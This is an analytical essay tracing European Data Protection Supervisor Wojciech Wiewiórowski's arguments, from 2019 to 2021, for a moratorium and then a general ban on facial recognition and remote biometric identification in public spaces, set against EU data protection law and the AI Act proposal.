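# Wojciech Wiewiórowski on banning facial recognition and remote biometric identification in public spaces

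## The office, the technology and the law before the AI Act

Wojciech Wiewiórowski is a Polish lawyer who has been European Data Protection Supervisor since December 2019. In 2019 he doubted that facial recognition was needed at all. In 2020 he backed a moratorium on its use in public spaces until stated conditions were met, and in 2021 he called for a general ban with no end date, covering all users and purposes. The AI Act of 2024, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, was much narrower, restricting one police use and allowing exceptions to that restriction.

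In EU documents, "remote biometric identification" means identifying people at a distance by their face, gait, voice or another bodily or behavioural trait, usually without their participation. Facial recognition is the best-known form. The argument is about the use of such identification in publicly accessible spaces, such as streets, stations and shops, whether publicly or privately owned.

### Wiewiórowski and his mandate

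European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the title of both an office and the person who heads it. Wiewiórowski ran the computerisation department of Poland's interior ministry, headed the Polish data protection authority from 2010 to 2014, and became Assistant Supervisor in December 2014, according to the EDPS biography *Wojciech Wiewiórowski*. When the Supervisor, Giovanni Buttarelli, died in August 2019, Wiewiórowski stood in for him, and on 6 December he began his own five-year term.

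That term ran out in December 2024 and nobody has replaced him. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that the Commission approved a shortlist late, which delayed the hearings until January 2025. Parliament's civil liberties committee then preferred Bruno Gencarelli, a Commission official, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs choose Bruno Gencarelli as top candidate for EU data protection watchdog*. Eunews reported that the member states' representatives backed Wiewiórowski. Parliament and the Council must appoint the Supervisor jointly, so neither could install its own candidate. *Too critical?*, from the German news site heise online, raised the possibility that his firmness had cost him votes, though the dispute it described was about the Commission's use of Microsoft 365, not facial recognition.

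Wiewiórowski has stayed on as a caretaker since then. Kelber (2026), a former head of Germany's federal data protection authority, complained in October that this damages an independent regulator. The EDPS home page still named Wiewiórowski as Supervisor in early December 2026.

### Orders for EU bodies, advice for everyone else

The EDPS has enforcement powers over a small set of bodies, the EU's own institutions. Under Regulation 2018/1725, the data protection law for those institutions, it can investigate an institution, order it to change how it handles personal data, or ban the processing. In March 2024 it found that the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke the rules. In *Annual Report 2025*, a speech to members of the European Parliament, Wiewiórowski (2026) reported that the office closed the case after the Commission changed its contracts and its technical and organisational measures.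 The office's powers also cover some facial images, because it audits large EU databases used for visas and asylum.

National data protection authorities supervise city police forces and supermarket chains, and the EDPS cannot order either to switch off a camera.

The office has only an advisory role in legislation, and Parliament and the Council are free to disregard its advice. The Commission must consult the office on proposals that affect the protection of personal data, and the office may also comment without being asked. In 2025 it answered 145 requests for consultation, almost 50% more than the year before, with 31 opinions, 78 formal comments and 36 informal comments.

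The Supervisor also cannot easily challenge in court a law he thinks is wrong. In January 2022 Wiewiórowski ordered Europol, the EU's police agency, to sort or delete large amounts of personal data it had stored without establishing what categories of people the data concerned. Some months later the legislators amended Europol's regulation to let the agency keep using data it had already collected, under certain conditions. Wiewiórowski challenged the amendment, but the General Court dismissed his action in 2023, ruling that the new provisions did not directly affect his own legal situation (Court of Justice of the EU, 2023, *The action brought by the European Data Protection Supervisor*).

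In November 2026 the Court of Justice came to the same result. According to Baldari (2026), in *La Corte di giustizia contro il Garante europeo dei dati*, the judges reasoned that the EDPS is not a constitutional organ of the Union and has a limited mandate. The Swedish blogger Alexandersson (2026), in *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös*, thinks the ruling leaves the office toothless but concedes that the judges did not declare the amendment lawful. They held only that this plaintiff could not challenge it in this way. An action by the EDPS against the police exceptions in the AI Act would probably meet the same obstacle before the court reached the merits. Wiewiórowski can do little about cameras in streets and shops except try to persuade others.

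### How a face becomes a match

*Facial recognition technology*, a 2019 paper by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), describes how the process works. Software first finds a face in an image. It then measures the face's features and turns them into a template, a mathematical representation that keeps only what is needed for comparison. Next it compares that template with one or more stored templates, and each comparison produces a score for how likely it is that the two images show the same person. A score above a set threshold counts as a match.

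What people do with this machinery varies a good deal, and much of the argument about bans depends on keeping the uses apart.

**Verification** checks one face against one claimed identity. At an automated passport gate, the traveller scans a passport, a camera takes a picture, and the system compares that picture with the passport photo. This doesn't require a central database, because the reference image can stay in the passport.

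**Identification** means finding out who an unknown person is by comparing their face with many others in a database. FRA mentions a football club that scans people at its stadium to pick out those it has barred from matches. The club cannot know in advance which visitors are barred, so the system has to make a template of every face it checks, including those of people who are not barred.

**Real-time identification** does the matching while people are being filmed. A camera at a station entrance compares passengers with a police watchlist as they walk in, and an officer can stop someone on the spot.

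**Post identification** means identifying people later, from recordings. After a burglary, for example, detectives might take a still from a shop's camera and run it against a database of known suspects. In 2019 the Swedish data protection authority let the police compare images from camera footage with a collection of more than 40,000 pictures.

Real-time and post identification can use the same software and database, but they differ in timing. Real-time matching can lead to an immediate arrest, but also to an immediate wrongful stop. Post matching leaves time for a human check, but it can be used on any stored footage, including footage of a demonstration or a clinic entrance.

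Systems of this kind also produce false positives, where they match an innocent passer-by to someone on the list, and false negatives, where they miss someone who is on it. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, lowering it does the reverse, and no setting eliminates both.

The number of people scanned matters as much as the error rate. In FRA's illustration, a hypothetical false positive rate of 1% means that the system wrongly flags 1,000 people out of 100,000. Suppose that ten people in that crowd are on the watchlist and the system catches nine of them. The police then get about 1,009 alerts, of which fewer than one in a hundred is correct. At a rate a hundred times lower, the same crowd would produce about ten false alerts alongside the nine correct ones. That would make the system far more usable, but FRA points out that even this rate means hundreds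 of wrong alerts in places that millions of people visit.

Live cameras are less accurate than passport gates because nobody controls the light, the distance or the angle of the head. FRA also reported higher error rates for women and people of colour, and noted that hardly anyone had examined how well the technology works on people with disabilities. These are serious objections, but accuracy had improved strongly since 2014, and a case against facial recognition that rested only on errors would weaken as systems improved. An objection to identification itself would still hold, because a perfectly accurate camera would identify more people.

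### The law already in force

Before the AI Act, the EU had no statute specifically on facial recognition, so general data protection law covered it. Under that law, a photograph of a face is personal data, but it becomes biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that allow the unique identification of the person. A shop that records its customers on video is therefore subject to the ordinary rules. If it adds face matching to the same cameras, it is processing data in the "special categories", which also include health records and political opinions.

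Which rules then apply depends on who is doing the matching.

| Who does the matching | Law | Basic rule | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop, a stadium or a city's transport company | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 9 | Prohibition, with exemptions | National data protection authority |
| National police | Law Enforcement Directive, Article 10 | Only where strictly necessary, with safeguards | National data protection authority |
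| An EU institution, in its ordinary administration | Regulation 2018/1725, Article 10 | Prohibition, with exemptions | EDPS |

Activities that concern national security fall outside the GDPR altogether.

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing biometric data to identify someone, with ten exemptions. The exemption for explicit consent suits a gym that offers its members a face scan as an alternative to a card. It hardly suits a street, where a camera operator cannot ask each pedestrian and anyone who refuses has nowhere else to walk. The exemption for data that people have "manifestly made public" is also an awkward fit, because people out walking show their faces but not the biometric templates made from them. The most important exemption for public spaces is substantial public interest. It requires a basis in EU or national law, and that law must be proportionate to its aim, respect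 the essence of the right to data protection and contain specific safeguards. A government that wants face matching at stadium gates can therefore try to legislate for it.

The rules for the police do not open with a prohibition of that kind. Article 10 of the Law Enforcement Directive allows them to process biometric data for identification only where this is "strictly necessary" and subject to appropriate safeguards. The processing must also be authorised by EU or national law, protect someone's vital interests, or involve data that the person has manifestly made public. In a 2023 case about police records in Bulgaria, the Court of Justice read "strictly necessary" as a tighter condition than ordinary necessity. Still, the directive leaves each member state to write the authorising law and each authority to judge what is strictly necessary.

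The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights ranks above both laws and protects private life in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8. Article 52 allows a limit on those rights only if it has a basis in law, leaves the essence of the right intact, is proportionate, and is necessary for an aim of general interest or to protect the rights of others.

When a child goes missing in a large station, live face matching is necessary only if it would really help to find the child and nothing less intrusive, such as giving staff a photograph or searching the recordings from one platform, would do as well. It is proportionate only if the gain justifies making a facial template of every traveller who passes through. A measure can be necessary but still disproportionate. The Charter binds the EU's legislators as well as the authorities that apply their laws, so both tests apply to a statute that permits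 the cameras as well as to the decision to switch them on.

The rules required a justification for each use of facial recognition but did not ban it, and regulators sometimes accepted the justification. Besides the Swedish approval for the police, the Danish authority approved automated facial recognition at football matches in 2019. Few live police systems existed in Europe that year, but Hungary was planning a network of 35,000 cameras with facial recognition capabilities. FRA found almost no case law on the subject. Supporters of case-by-case control could say that the law already had the right tests and lacked only practice in using them, while people who feared that the cameras would be in place before courts ruled had reason to want a rule that did not depend on those rulings.

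### Whose view a document records

Wiewiórowski has stated his position in three kinds of text. Blog posts and speeches under his own name are the best evidence of what he himself thinks. They have no legal effect, and he can use them to explore ideas or to go further than a lawyer would in a memorandum.

A formal EDPS opinion is the office's legal advice on a particular proposal. Wiewiórowski is responsible for it, but it follows the Commission's text, so it may leave out a point simply because the proposal did not raise it.

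Joint texts need the most careful reading. The EDPS writes them with the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), whose members are the national data protection authorities and the EDPS. Because the wording has to satisfy many regulators, a joint text is good evidence of what Wiewiórowski was willing to sign but weaker evidence of what he would have written alone. It carries more political weight than a blog post because it is backed by the national authorities, which supervise police forces and shops.

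In 2019, Wiewiórowski was already more openly sceptical of facial recognition than his office was. In a blog post that autumn, under his own name, he doubted that there was any need for it. The later press release on his appointment, EDPS's *Wojciech Wiewiórowski to serve as European Data Protection Supervisor from 2019-2024* (2019), listed it with blockchain and quantum computing among the challenges on which he would give "objective and informed advice".

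## From doubt to a moratorium, 2019 to 2020

### Five legal doubts

In his blog post *Facial recognition* of 28 October, Wiewiórowski (2019) gave two reasons for the technology's spread. Politicians were responding to a popular fear that linked foreigners crossing borders with crime and terrorism, and some people liked not having to show a document. Verification at a border seemed unobjectionable to him, at least at first sight, but he called identifying an unknown person from a large database "another level of intrusion". He then discussed five legal points.

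Wiewiórowski started from the GDPR's general prohibition on using biometric data to identify people, so an operator has to find an exemption.

His second point was necessity. The more a measure restricts a fundamental right, the stronger the proof of need must be, and he asked whether there was any evidence yet "that we need the technology at all". Efficiency and convenience did not count as proof. The argument is strong against an operator who has no evidence, but evidence of need would weaken it, such as a trial in which cameras found missing children whom station staff could not have found.

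Third, he doubted that there could be a valid legal basis, since people can't opt out of cameras in a public space, let alone opt in. But he conceded that legislators could authorise necessary and proportionate uses, so a law limited to those uses would resolve this doubt.

The fourth doubt concerned transparency. The public did not know who had access to the data, how long they kept it or who was responsible for an automated decision. Many systems also used pictures that companies had collected from the internet without permission, so the origin of the data was almost impossible to trace. Legislators could fix much of this too, by requiring registers and deletion dates, but they could hardly give people a choice about pictures that companies had already collected.

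Wiewiórowski's last point concerned accuracy and data minimisation, the rule that nobody should collect more personal data than a purpose requires. He thought the two conflicted, because developers who want fewer errors seek more faces to train on, and he believed no amount of data would eliminate bias and false matches. He was probably right that errors will never reach zero, but the law does not require perfection. The point about minimisation would still hold if the technology improved, although it applies more to the companies that build these systems than to a police force that buys one.

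### The argument from dignity

Wiewiórowski considered facial recognition an ethical question for a democratic society, not only a privacy problem. In his view, a person's face is part of her identity and sense of being unique, and she is free to cover it or change how it looks. When powerful companies and governments turn it into an object for automatic measurement and sorting, they affect her dignity, even if no authoritarian state uses the result to oppress people.

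This argument does not depend on error rates or missing statutes. But a passport gate also measures faces, and he had not objected to that, so measurement alone cannot be what offends dignity. Perhaps the difference is that the traveller at the gate knows about the check, takes part in it and has claimed an identity for the machine to confirm, but the post does not develop this point. He returned to the contrast in a blog post of 21 February 2020. *EU*, a summary on the regulatory news service DataGuidance, reports that he called identification in a public place significantly more intrusive than unlocking a phone with one's face.

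He also saw more tangible harms. Operators tended to test the technology on the poor, ethnic minorities, migrants and children. Combined with other data, it could deter people from speaking or gathering freely. Protesters in Hong Kong had worn masks to avoid facial recognition, and a new law had then banned the masks. He expected pressure to extend recognition to gait, emotions and brainwaves.

He concluded that the EU should first determine whether a democratic society can ever permit facial recognition, and consider safeguards only if the answer was yes. He mentioned that several jurisdictions had moved towards a moratorium, but did not yet ask for one himself.

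### A ban that lasted one draft

In January 2020 the press obtained a draft of the Commission's White Paper on artificial intelligence, a policy document meant to prepare legislation. Stolton's Euractiv article, *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI ‘White Paper’*, quoted a passage that would prohibit private and public actors from using facial recognition in public spaces "for a definite period (e.g. 3–5 years)". The Commission wanted the time to develop a sound way of assessing the technology's effects and managing its risks. Such a ban would have disrupted Germany's plans for automatic facial recognition at 134 railway stations and 14 airports.

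The ban was never the Commission's preferred choice, however. It belonged to one of five options, and Stolton reported that the most likely outcome was a combination of three others. Statewatch's *EU mulls five-year ban on facial recognition tech in public areas*, a notice from a civil liberties group, quoted the draft's view that it would be "preferable to focus at this stage on full implementation" of the GDPR. Gasparotti and Harta (2020), in *European Strategy on artificial intelligence*, noted that the Commission was also considering exceptions to the ban for research and for "security purposes". Depending on the drafting, the security exception could have exempted most police cameras. Gasparotti and Harta, analysts at the think tank cep, feared that a complete ban would hold back European developers in a market that foreign companies already dominated.

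By 21 January a newer draft no longer contained the moratorium, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission abandons idea of a moratorium on facial recognition*. Three days later, closing a data protection conference in Brussels, Wiewiórowski (2020), in *CPDP 2020*, described how a friend had left a hotel lift in China on the wrong floor and set off an alarm through the facial recognition cameras. He said his office now joined calls for a moratorium "or even an outright ban" on the technology in public places. He added that automated recognition in public, whether of face, gait or fingerprints, might be a good place to start prohibiting harmful data practices.

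The final White Paper came out on 19 February without a moratorium. Instead, the Commission promised a broad European debate on the circumstances, "if any", that might justify remote biometric identification in public places. Statewatch's *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition* recorded a complaint from Diego Naranjo of European Digital Rights, an association of campaign groups, that the EU ought to prevent such systems from being deployed while nobody fully understood their effects.

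Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital affairs, had suggested a few days earlier that existing law was sufficient. The Next Web's *Automated facial recognition breaches GDPR, says EU digital chief* (2020) quoted her as saying that under the GDPR people should not use the technology "because you cannot get consent". Her argument was too simple, because the White Paper named substantial public interest, not consent, as the main ground for such processing. The Commission's plan also left operators free to install cameras while the debate over whether to allow them continued.

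### Opinion 4/2020

Wiewiórowski formally answered the White Paper in Opinion 4/2020 of 29 June, in which the EDPS (2020) supported a moratorium on automated recognition of human features in public spaces across the EU. The features included faces, gait, fingerprints, DNA, voice, keystrokes and "other biometric or behavioural signals". This broad list would have prevented an operator from replacing a forbidden face scanner with a gait scanner, although including DNA looks excessive because nobody reads it from a passing crowd. The moratorium would have applied to both police and shopkeepers, and unlike the leaked draft it had no general exception for security.

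The office saw two separate problems in remote biometric identification. The first is identifying people from a distance, in large numbers and sometimes secretly. The second is processing their biometric data in the same way, even without identifying them. The second problem includes cameras used to guess people's emotions from their faces, which the opinion also treats as a serious privacy concern. It suggests that technologies with either feature may need the same limits, whether or not they use AI.

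Much of the case rests on function creep, the use of a system for purposes other than its original one. Identification systems are easy to hide, and operators often present them as experiments. Once the cameras and software are in place, they can easily be put to new uses. In the spring of 2020 some people were already proposing to use them against the pandemic, by measuring the distance between pedestrians, checking for masks or taking temperatures. The EDPS warned that some of these uses might fall outside the GDPR and still have a chilling effect.

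These were proposals, so they show a temptation to expand uses more than actual function creep. Wiewiórowski gave a better precedent in a speech that October, when he observed that authorities had used number plate recognition for more and more purposes over the years. The usual safeguard against function creep is data protection law, which limits data to the purpose it was collected for. But the government that installs a camera network can often change the law that limits it, so a narrow first use is less reassuring than it looks.

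The EDPS wanted the moratorium to allow an "informed and democratic debate" and to last until the EU and its member states had all appropriate safeguards, including a comprehensive legal framework to guarantee proportionality "for the specific use case". The leaked draft, by contrast, would have ended its ban after a number of years. The EDPS did not say who would decide whether the debate had been informed enough or the safeguards were good enough.

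The moratorium's second condition assumes that some uses could become lawful. That is milder than the question in the 2019 post, although the EDPS still wanted an assessment of whether the technology was "even desired". It is also hard to reconcile with an earlier paragraph of the same opinion, where the EDPS wrote that applications such as live facial recognition may interfere with rights so deeply that they call the essence of those rights into question. There the EDPS also urged the Commission to apply the precautionary principle, which means restricting a practice with potentially serious harms before anyone fully understands them. By writing "may", the EDPS avoided deciding whether live facial recognition destroys the essence of a right, which the Charter never allows. If it does, no legal framework could make it proportionate, and the moratorium would never end.

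In paragraph 67, the office envisages that public authorities might use remote biometric identification in a national emergency, such as a health crisis. Such use would have to meet the conditions already in the Charter and the GDPR, such as a legal basis, proportionality and specific safeguards. It would also have to be transparent, accountable, compatible with human dignity and clearly limited in time. The opinion does not make clear whether an authority that met these conditions could use the technology during the moratorium or only afterwards. The explicit time limit is the most useful of the added conditions. It directly addresses function creep, because a system that must be removed when the emergency ends has less time to be put to other uses.

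On 1 July, Wiewiórowski said he would try to convince the Commission that a moratorium "might be useful in many situations" where technologies were not mature enough or people had not discussed them enough, according to *EDPS’ call for a moratorium on Facial Recognition in public places*, a report on the site AI-Regulation.com. He also said that somebody had tracked him in this way at least twice, and that he felt this had invaded his privacy and "even" his intimacy.

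### What he accepted and what he rejected

Wiewiórowski accepted some uses of biometrics. In *The State of Biometrics*, a speech on 7 October to the Biometrics Institute, which promotes responsible use of the technology, Wiewiórowski (2020) said that his office had accepted biometric systems for security at EU institutions in a limited number of cases. It had objected when institutions wanted to use biometrics to monitor their staff's working hours and leave. The biometric check was unnecessary because a signature, an attendance sheet or a magnetic badge would do the job with less intrusion.

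The badge example also shows why he wanted to separate accuracy from necessity and proportionality. A fingerprint clock that never made a mistake would still be unnecessary. "We should not use a perfect system that we do not need," he told his audience. Separating them corrected a weakness in the 2019 post, which had relied partly on errors, so a vendor could no longer answer him with a better benchmark score.

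His worries extended beyond cameras in the street to data breaches, after which people cannot replace their faces. In 2019 security researchers had found an unprotected database of 28 million records from a biometric access system, including fingerprints and photographs of faces. He also named two companies whose practices he considered clear abuses. Clearview AI had gathered three billion images from websites such as Facebook and YouTube and sold its search service to law enforcement. PimEyes, then a Polish platform, let anyone upload a photograph and see where else that face appeared online, so a stranger could secretly photograph someone in the street and look them up. In June the EDPB had already expressed doubts that using Clearview was legal in the EU, according to Statewatch's *Controversial US facial recognition technology likely illegal, EU body says*.

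A moratorium on recognition in public spaces might not have stopped either company, because someone who takes a snapshot may run the search at home without deploying anything in the street. The two examples still make ordinary cameras more worrying, because a face that once could be matched only in police files may now lead to a name, an employer and holiday pictures.

He was much less accommodating about public spaces. He argued that the fear of surveillance is enough to change behaviour, so the chilling effect would be the same whether the cameras were everywhere or only in some places. That seems overstated, because people who know that one square has cameras can meet in another, and they would be worse off if every square had them. The argument is stronger when nobody can tell which cameras recognise faces, which may often be the case because these systems are so easy to hide.

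Two weeks later, at a forum of the EU's cybersecurity agency, Wiewiórowski (2020) went further in *ENISA Annual Privacy Forum*. He warned that if authorities and companies put remote facial recognition everywhere they wanted it, "we could be tracked everywhere in the world", and he did not believe anyone could reconcile this with the values and rights that democratic societies rest on. Although this already sounded like an argument for a permanent ban, he still called for a moratorium aimed at a debate and a legal framework.

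### The Spanish supermarkets

His main example of a use that might fail the necessity test came from Spain, where a large supermarket chain had installed facial recognition in, by his count, 40 shops. The system scanned every customer to detect the few people whom courts had banned. He told the Biometrics Institute that the first question should be whether the shops needed the system and whether the aim justified scanning everyone else, not whether it was accurate enough. The Spanish data protection authority had begun an investigation in July 2020, and he was looking forward to its findings.

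The chain was Mercadona. IT Pro's *Supermarket chain faces GDPR probe over facial recognition system* reports that early in the investigation the authority told a reporter it had reservations about whether the system complied with data protection rules. Mercadona removed the system in May 2021, according to Letslaw's *Mercadona sanctioned by the AEPD*. On 27 July 2021 the authority fined the company €2.52 million for unlawful use of facial recognition. The law firm Hunton's *Spanish DPA fines supermarket chain 2520000 EUR for unlawful use* puts the number of shops at 48 and notes that the cameras also captured children and Mercadona employees.

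The result supported Wiewiórowski's doubts about such systems, but its support for a moratorium is less clear. A national regulator had stopped the practice under existing law, the approach favoured in the Commission's leaked draft. However, the system ran for months, and the fine came about a year after the investigation opened. A moratorium would have protected the supermarket's customers from the first day. The case is also of limited relevance to the police, who work under a different law and can often rely on a statute that a supermarket does not have.

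### Too blunt or too timid

The computer scientist Andrew Ng attacked the idea of a moratorium as soon as the Commission's draft leaked. In *The Problem With the EU’s Moratorium on Face Recognition*, a letter to his newsletter's readers, Ng (2020) welcomed the EU's concern for human rights but called a long halt a "blunt instrument" and a terrible idea. He argued that five years is an eternity in AI and that European teams would fall behind those in the United States and China. The EU might then have to license the technology from the countries it had hoped to do better than.

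Ng was writing about the three-to-five-year ban the Commission was considering, months before Opinion 4/2020, and Wiewiórowski seems never to have answered him. Part of Ng's objection does not apply to the EDPS proposal, which would have halted deployment in public spaces but not laboratory research. The leaked Commission draft also considered an exception for research. Ng could reply that companies without customers at home will not invest for long, which is a fair point about an open-ended halt. But the unsolved problems on which he wanted Europe to make progress included tracking people across several cameras and recognising them when they leave the frame and come back. Those abilities would make Wiewiórowski's fear of being tracked everywhere come true. The two men disagreed about whether such tracking should be used in Europe's streets at all, and an argument about competitiveness cannot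 settle that question.

The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom thought a moratorium was too weak. It had made its case to the EDPS and other campaigners at the PrivacyCamp meeting, and its *We need to be bolder* addresses the 2019 blog post directly. The group agreed with Wiewiórowski that convenience is not necessity, but doubted that this argument would help much, because governments had introduced so many surveillance measures with little proof of need. It also did not want to rely on the technology's errors, which engineers might reduce to a level that politicians would accept, and it suspected that the technology "becomes more dangerous, the better it works". It thought asking for a new legal framework was risky, because this implied that existing law was unclear. The group believed that existing law already prohibited facial recognition surveillance in public spaces and that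 regulators should enforce it.

The group warned that a moratorium would mainly give the public time to get used to the technology, companies time to lobby and find customers, and campaigners time to tire. This is only partly convincing. A binding halt would keep the cameras out of stations and squares, where people would otherwise get used to them fastest. But it would not stop the lobbying, and people would still get used to face scans on their phones and at airports. The claim that the law was already clear is also doubtful, given the exemption for substantial public interest and the Swedish and Danish approvals.

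The group's argument about how a moratorium ends was stronger. If a comprehensive legal framework ends the moratorium, a government that wants the cameras has an incentive to write one quickly and can widen it later, for instance by classifying peaceful activists as extremists. Wiewiórowski does not appear to have replied to this directly either. He had mentioned an outright ban in January 2020, but he supported a moratorium for the rest of the year, and in April 2021 he regretted that the Commission had ignored his call for one.

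## The case for a general ban, 2021

When the Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, it went further than its White Paper and included a prohibition on live facial recognition by the police, but it did not adopt a moratorium or a complete ban.

### A prohibition for the police only

The Commission's proposal would have allowed law enforcement authorities to use real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for only three purposes. The first was to search for particular potential victims of crime, including missing children. The second was to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a terrorist attack. The third, by far the widest, was to find people suspected of certain crimes. It covered 32 categories of offence from the European Arrest Warrant, from murder and terrorism to fraud, swindling and product piracy,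 as long as national law set a maximum sentence of at least three years.

A judge or an independent administrative authority would have to authorise each use in advance, although in urgent cases the police could start first and seek authorisation later. The exceptions would apply only in member states that wrote them into national law, so any government could keep the prohibition without exceptions.

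Many uses fell outside the prohibition. In *AI Act proposal*, a presentation to member states that September, the Commission official Kilian Gross (2021) described the Act's prohibitions as "deliberately narrow". He gave two examples of uses they would not cover: scanning fans outside the stadium of the Danish football club Brøndby, and police analysis of stored footage to identify offenders, as after the G20 summit in Hamburg. Both would count as "high-risk", so the systems would have to meet technical requirements and pass an assessment before going on sale, and data protection law would still apply.

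### A temporary ban or a permanent one?

The EDPS responded on 23 April. ActuIA reported that Wiewiórowski was "proud of this initiative" and welcomed its coverage of EU institutions and its risk-based approach. But he regretted that the Commission had not addressed his office's calls for a moratorium. The office would keep arguing for "a stricter approach" to automated recognition in public spaces, whether by companies, administrations or the police.

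Reporters disagreed about what he was asking for. GRC World Forums wrote of a "temporary ban", while ID Tech, in *European Data Protection Supervisor Calls for Full Facial Recognition Ban* (2021), and Agence Europe, in *European Data Protection Supervisor believes it necessary to ban remote biometric identification* (2021), understood him to want a prohibition. The official release allows both readings. Its title called a ban "necessary", a word that the law firm Wiggin repeated in the heading of its summary, *European Data Protection Supervisor welcomes European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act*, but the only specific measure in the statement was the moratorium. The office had probably not yet committed to a duration for the ban.

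Wiewiórowski also spoke that month on a panel of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), with officials from the UK and Canada. According to Biometric Update's *Nuance and focus the watchwords on facial recognition for more privacy officials*, he thought a general ban on facial recognition for identification made more sense than banning every use of the technology. He contrasted searching a database for a face with checking a biometric passport. He also said that accuracy and bias were real problems but not his office's top priority, because everyone involved with AI already wants it to be accurate.

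The trade site took this as a sign of nuance. He had already accepted verification at borders in 2019, so it was hardly a retreat. At least in the site's paraphrase, he was now talking about a general ban instead of a moratorium.

### The argument of the joint opinion

The day after publishing its proposal, the Commission asked the EDPS and the EDPB for a joint opinion, which they adopted on 18 June. *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021* (EDPB and EDPS, 2021) warned that the Act's list of prohibitions had so many limits that it could be "meaningless in practice". It argues for a stricter rule on public spaces in paragraphs 27 to 32.

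The regulators first objected to the number of people affected. To find a few individuals, an operator has to process the biometric data of everyone who passes through an airport or station, and most of them have given the police no reason to look at them. The regulators considered this a serious problem of proportionality. Margrethe Vestager of the Commission acknowledged the scale in The Portugal News (2021), describing remote biometric identification as a practice in which "many people are tracked at the same time" and calling any such use highly risky for fundamental rights.

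The people who are scanned can also do little about it. They may not even notice, because they don't have to stop or touch a sensor. The regulators thought nobody had worked out how to inform people properly or how they could exercise their rights in time. A sign at the station entrance would help somewhat, but commuters who read it would still have to go through the station to catch their train.

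Their third premise was that such systems irreversibly damage people's reasonable expectation of being anonymous in public, which discourages them from speaking, gathering and moving about freely. Writing to members of the European Parliament in May, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen (2021) agreed that mass surveillance risked a chilling effect. "Irreversible" seems too strong, because a city can take its cameras down. The word fits better when police already have a record of someone's presence at a demonstration.

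The regulators then criticised the limits of the Commission's prohibition. The Commission had distinguished real-time from post identification by whether there was a "significant delay", but a mass system can identify thousands of people within a few hours. If the police identify protesters from recordings, people may stay away from the next protest just as they would with live cameras. The Commission had singled out live use because it has immediate effects and leaves little time to check a match. Those concerns matter a great deal to someone whom the police stop by mistake, but a ban limited to live use does not protect a protester whom they correctly identify from a recording the next day.

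The regulators did not think a system's purpose made it harmless. They argued that a private security company that scans faces threatens privacy and data protection in the same way as a police force. This is convincing about the scan itself, but the consequences differ, because a shop can turn a customer away while the police can arrest her. The Commission therefore had some reason to start with the police, but not to exclude shops.

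Their last premise was that the number of potential suspects will almost always be "high enough" to justify using the system continuously. A large city always has someone wanted for one of the 32 categories of offence. If a search for each of those people is justified, the limited searches may add up to permanent surveillance.

### What they wanted to prohibit

The regulators concluded that the EU needed a general ban on using AI to recognise human features automatically in publicly accessible spaces, "in any context". They repeated the 2020 list of features. The ban would have covered live and recorded images, and use by shops as well as police.

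Wiewiórowski and the EDPB's chair, Andrea Jelinek, presented the opinion on 21 June. In *EDPB & EDPS call for ban on use of AI* (2021), they said that remote biometric identification in public spaces "means the end of anonymity" there, and they called a general ban "the necessary starting point". They also asked for a precautionary approach. A precautionary approach fits a moratorium better than a permanent ban, because people may find a risk acceptable once they understand it.

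In the joint opinion, the regulators also called for a ban on large-scale remote identification online, which could have covered PimEyes and Clearview AI. The Commission's prohibition covered only physical places. The regulators argued only briefly for the online ban, saying that since the Commission wanted to list all the AI systems that should be prohibited, it should include this one for consistency.

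Two related bans concerned systems that need not identify anyone. The first covered AI that uses biometrics to sort people by ethnicity, gender, political or sexual orientation, or other grounds on which EU law prohibits discrimination. The second covered AI that infers people's emotions, with exceptions for certain health or research purposes, such as use with patients for whom it is important. At the IAPP panel, Wiewiórowski had mentioned a bank that used facial recognition to monitor its tellers' emotions without their knowledge. A ban on identification alone would not have helped the tellers, because the bank already knew who they were.

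The main difference between the 2020 moratorium and the general ban was that the moratorium could have ended with a legal framework. The Commission could have presented its proposal as that framework, since it included judicial authorisation, limits on time and place, and technical requirements. By June 2021 the regulators no longer offered governments a condition to meet. They wrote that they "cannot discern how this type of practice" could pass the tests of necessity and proportionality.

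That sentence directly follows the one about online spaces, so the regulators may have meant only online identification. Even so, their ban on recognition in physical spaces had no end date, no condition for lifting it and no provision for emergencies like the one in Opinion 4/2020.

Some campaigners explicitly rejected a moratorium. An open letter published by AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of algorithms, granted that a moratorium would allow time for evidence and debate, but predicted that both would only confirm that the technology was incompatible with human rights. The UN human rights office still asked only for a moratorium that September, according to Biometric Update's *UN rights report calls for moratorium on remote biometrics in public*.

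### Ten wanted passengers

An example with invented numbers shows how much of the argument depends on errors. Suppose 100,000 passengers pass through a station in a day and ten of them are wanted. The cameras find all ten, but they also wrongly match 0.1% of the other 99,990, or about 100 people. Only about one in eleven of the alerts the police receive is then correct, and up to 100 innocent people may have to prove who they are.

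Suppose the system never makes a mistake, so all ten alerts the police receive are correct. It still makes facial templates of 99,990 people whom nobody is looking for, or 9,999 for each wanted person. The people who aren't wanted still have no practical way to refuse. The system will also find a journalist without fail if someone adds her to the watchlist.

A supporter of the cameras could argue that the other passengers lose very little if the system deletes their templates within a second. Nobody learns their names, so "the end of anonymity" is an exaggeration in their case. This is a good argument if the deletion works and the list stays short. But the passengers cannot check either condition, and making a template legally counts as processing their data even if nobody keeps it. Whether ten arrests justify this processing depends on what the ten people have done and whether the police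 could have found them in another way. To defend a general ban, the regulators have to show that no answers to those questions could ever justify it.

### Does existing law already do the work?

Five days after the proposal came out, officials from the Commission, Europol and the Belgian police discussed it with academics and companies such as Microsoft and the biometrics supplier IDEMIA. *Facial Recognition in the Draft European AI Regulation*, the report of the meeting, does not attribute remarks to individuals. Some participants pointed out that EU law already prohibited police use in principle, and the report stresses that courts and regulators had stopped some private and public systems. In February 2020 a French court had ruled against a trial at two high schools because it did not meet the requirements for consent or pass the test of less intrusive means.

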